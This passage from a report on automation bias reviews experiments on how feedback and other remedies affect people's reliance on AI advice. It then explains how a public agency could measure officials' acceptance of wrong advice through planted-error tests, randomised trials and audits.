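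The annotation experiment had a similar result. Its participants received no feedback, and those who began with three wrong figures later accepted the AI's figures about as often as those who began with three right ones. By contrast, Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on controlling industrial processes in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards.

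Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues learned from feedback which chatbot to trust, but not which of its claims to trust. Unless they were already very confident in their own answer, a false answer persuaded them about as easily as a true one. Feedback can bring a person's overall level of reliance closer to the ideal without removing what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from following the system on the wrong cases.

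In the last experiment, in which participants always received feedback, they followed chatbots 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. A good record also raised trust in the chatbots more than in the human advisers. As in Greubel and colleagues' experiment with index funds, the chatbots and the human advisers wrote their own arguments, so better arguments from the chatbots may explain at least part of the gap.

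Feedback can also make predictions worse. In the 2019 experiment on risk scores, some participants learned after each prediction what the defendant or borrower had done. On the scale where the model alone scores 1, this group scored only 0.01 for defendants and 0.33 for loans, well below participants who saw the same risk scores without feedback. Many in the feedback group began to predict risks of 0 or 100 per cent after the first case.

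The difference probably comes from what the feedback showed. A physics question has one right answer, so a person who learns it also learns whether the adviser was right. A defendant with a 30 per cent risk either returns to court or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that the figure was wrong. An official who uses risk scores would learn more from a summary of many cases, such as the share of households scoring 7 that had committed fraud, although this would cover only the households that somebody investigated.

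None of the remedies in the table clearly reduced both kinds of error. A dash means the experiment gave no clear separate result.

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking (Buçinca and colleagues) | Fell on one of two measures | Probably rose | No clear change |
| Deciding first (2019 risk scores) | – | – | Rose slightly |
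| Highlighted path (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fell in hard mazes | – | Rose in hard mazes |
| Typing in the right figure (Beck and colleagues) | Rose | Fell | No clear change |
| Responsibility for overall performance (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) | Fell | – | Rose |
| Warning about errors (Kupfer and colleagues) | – | – | No clear change |
| Feedback on right answers (Jones and colleagues) | Fell for a bad adviser | – | – |
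| Feedback on single outcomes (2019 risk scores) | – | – | Fell |

### What an agency could measure itself

An agency can test whether these results apply to its own staff. It can take closed files whose right answers it knows, attach correct advice to most of them and wrong advice to the rest, and ask officials to decide them. It should count accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice separately, as Beck and colleagues did. The planted errors should vary, because a test with only swapped digits would overstate how well officials catch errors.

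Wrong advice should also be about as rare in the test as in daily work, because officials who meet an error in every second file will soon start looking for errors. If the agency mixes test files into the normal workload to reproduce its time pressure, it has to use invented or closed cases and make sure no decision on them takes effect. It can attribute the same advice to a colleague in a random half of the files to find out whether officials treat advice from machines differently from advice from people.

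To test a remedy, the agency would give it to a random half of its officials. The main danger is that the test will be large enough to detect the benefit but too small to detect the harm. Suppose a new screen design cuts the share of wrong advice that officials accept from 50 to 35 per cent but raises the share of right advice that they reject from 5 to 7 per cent. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the design prevents 1.5 mistakes per 100 files but causes 1.8, so decisions get slightly worse.

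For an 80 per cent chance of detecting each effect, the agency needs, in each group, about 170 decisions on wrong advice to detect the benefit and about 2,200 decisions on right advice to detect the harm. Both numbers would be higher if each official decided many files, because one person's decisions resemble each other. An agency that ran only the smaller test would probably adopt the design and announce that it had reduced automation bias.

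Planted errors show how officials handle mistakes that someone anticipated. An audit of real decisions can find other mistakes. A second official decides a random sample of files again without seeing the system's advice or the first decision, since either could anchor her. The sample has to include both files where the first official accepted the advice and files where he overrode it.

Suppose officials decided 10,000 files last year and overrode the system on 500 of them. An auditor examines 100 overrides and agrees with 60, which suggests that about 300 of the 500 were right and 200 were wrong. She also examines 200 accepted recommendations and finds 6 that the official should have rejected. If that 3 per cent rate holds for all 9,500 accepted files, officials missed about 285 errors, which an audit of overrides alone would not have found. Officials therefore caught about half of the system's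 585 mistakes and introduced 200 of their own, leaving about 100 fewer wrong decisions than if they had followed every recommendation.

The auditor can be wrong too, so a third official should look at the files on which the first two disagree. The estimate of missed errors rests on only six files, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to about 600. To estimate the rate to within 1 percentage point either way, the agency would have to audit about 1,100 accepted recommendations, which would take one official about 15 weeks at half an hour per file.
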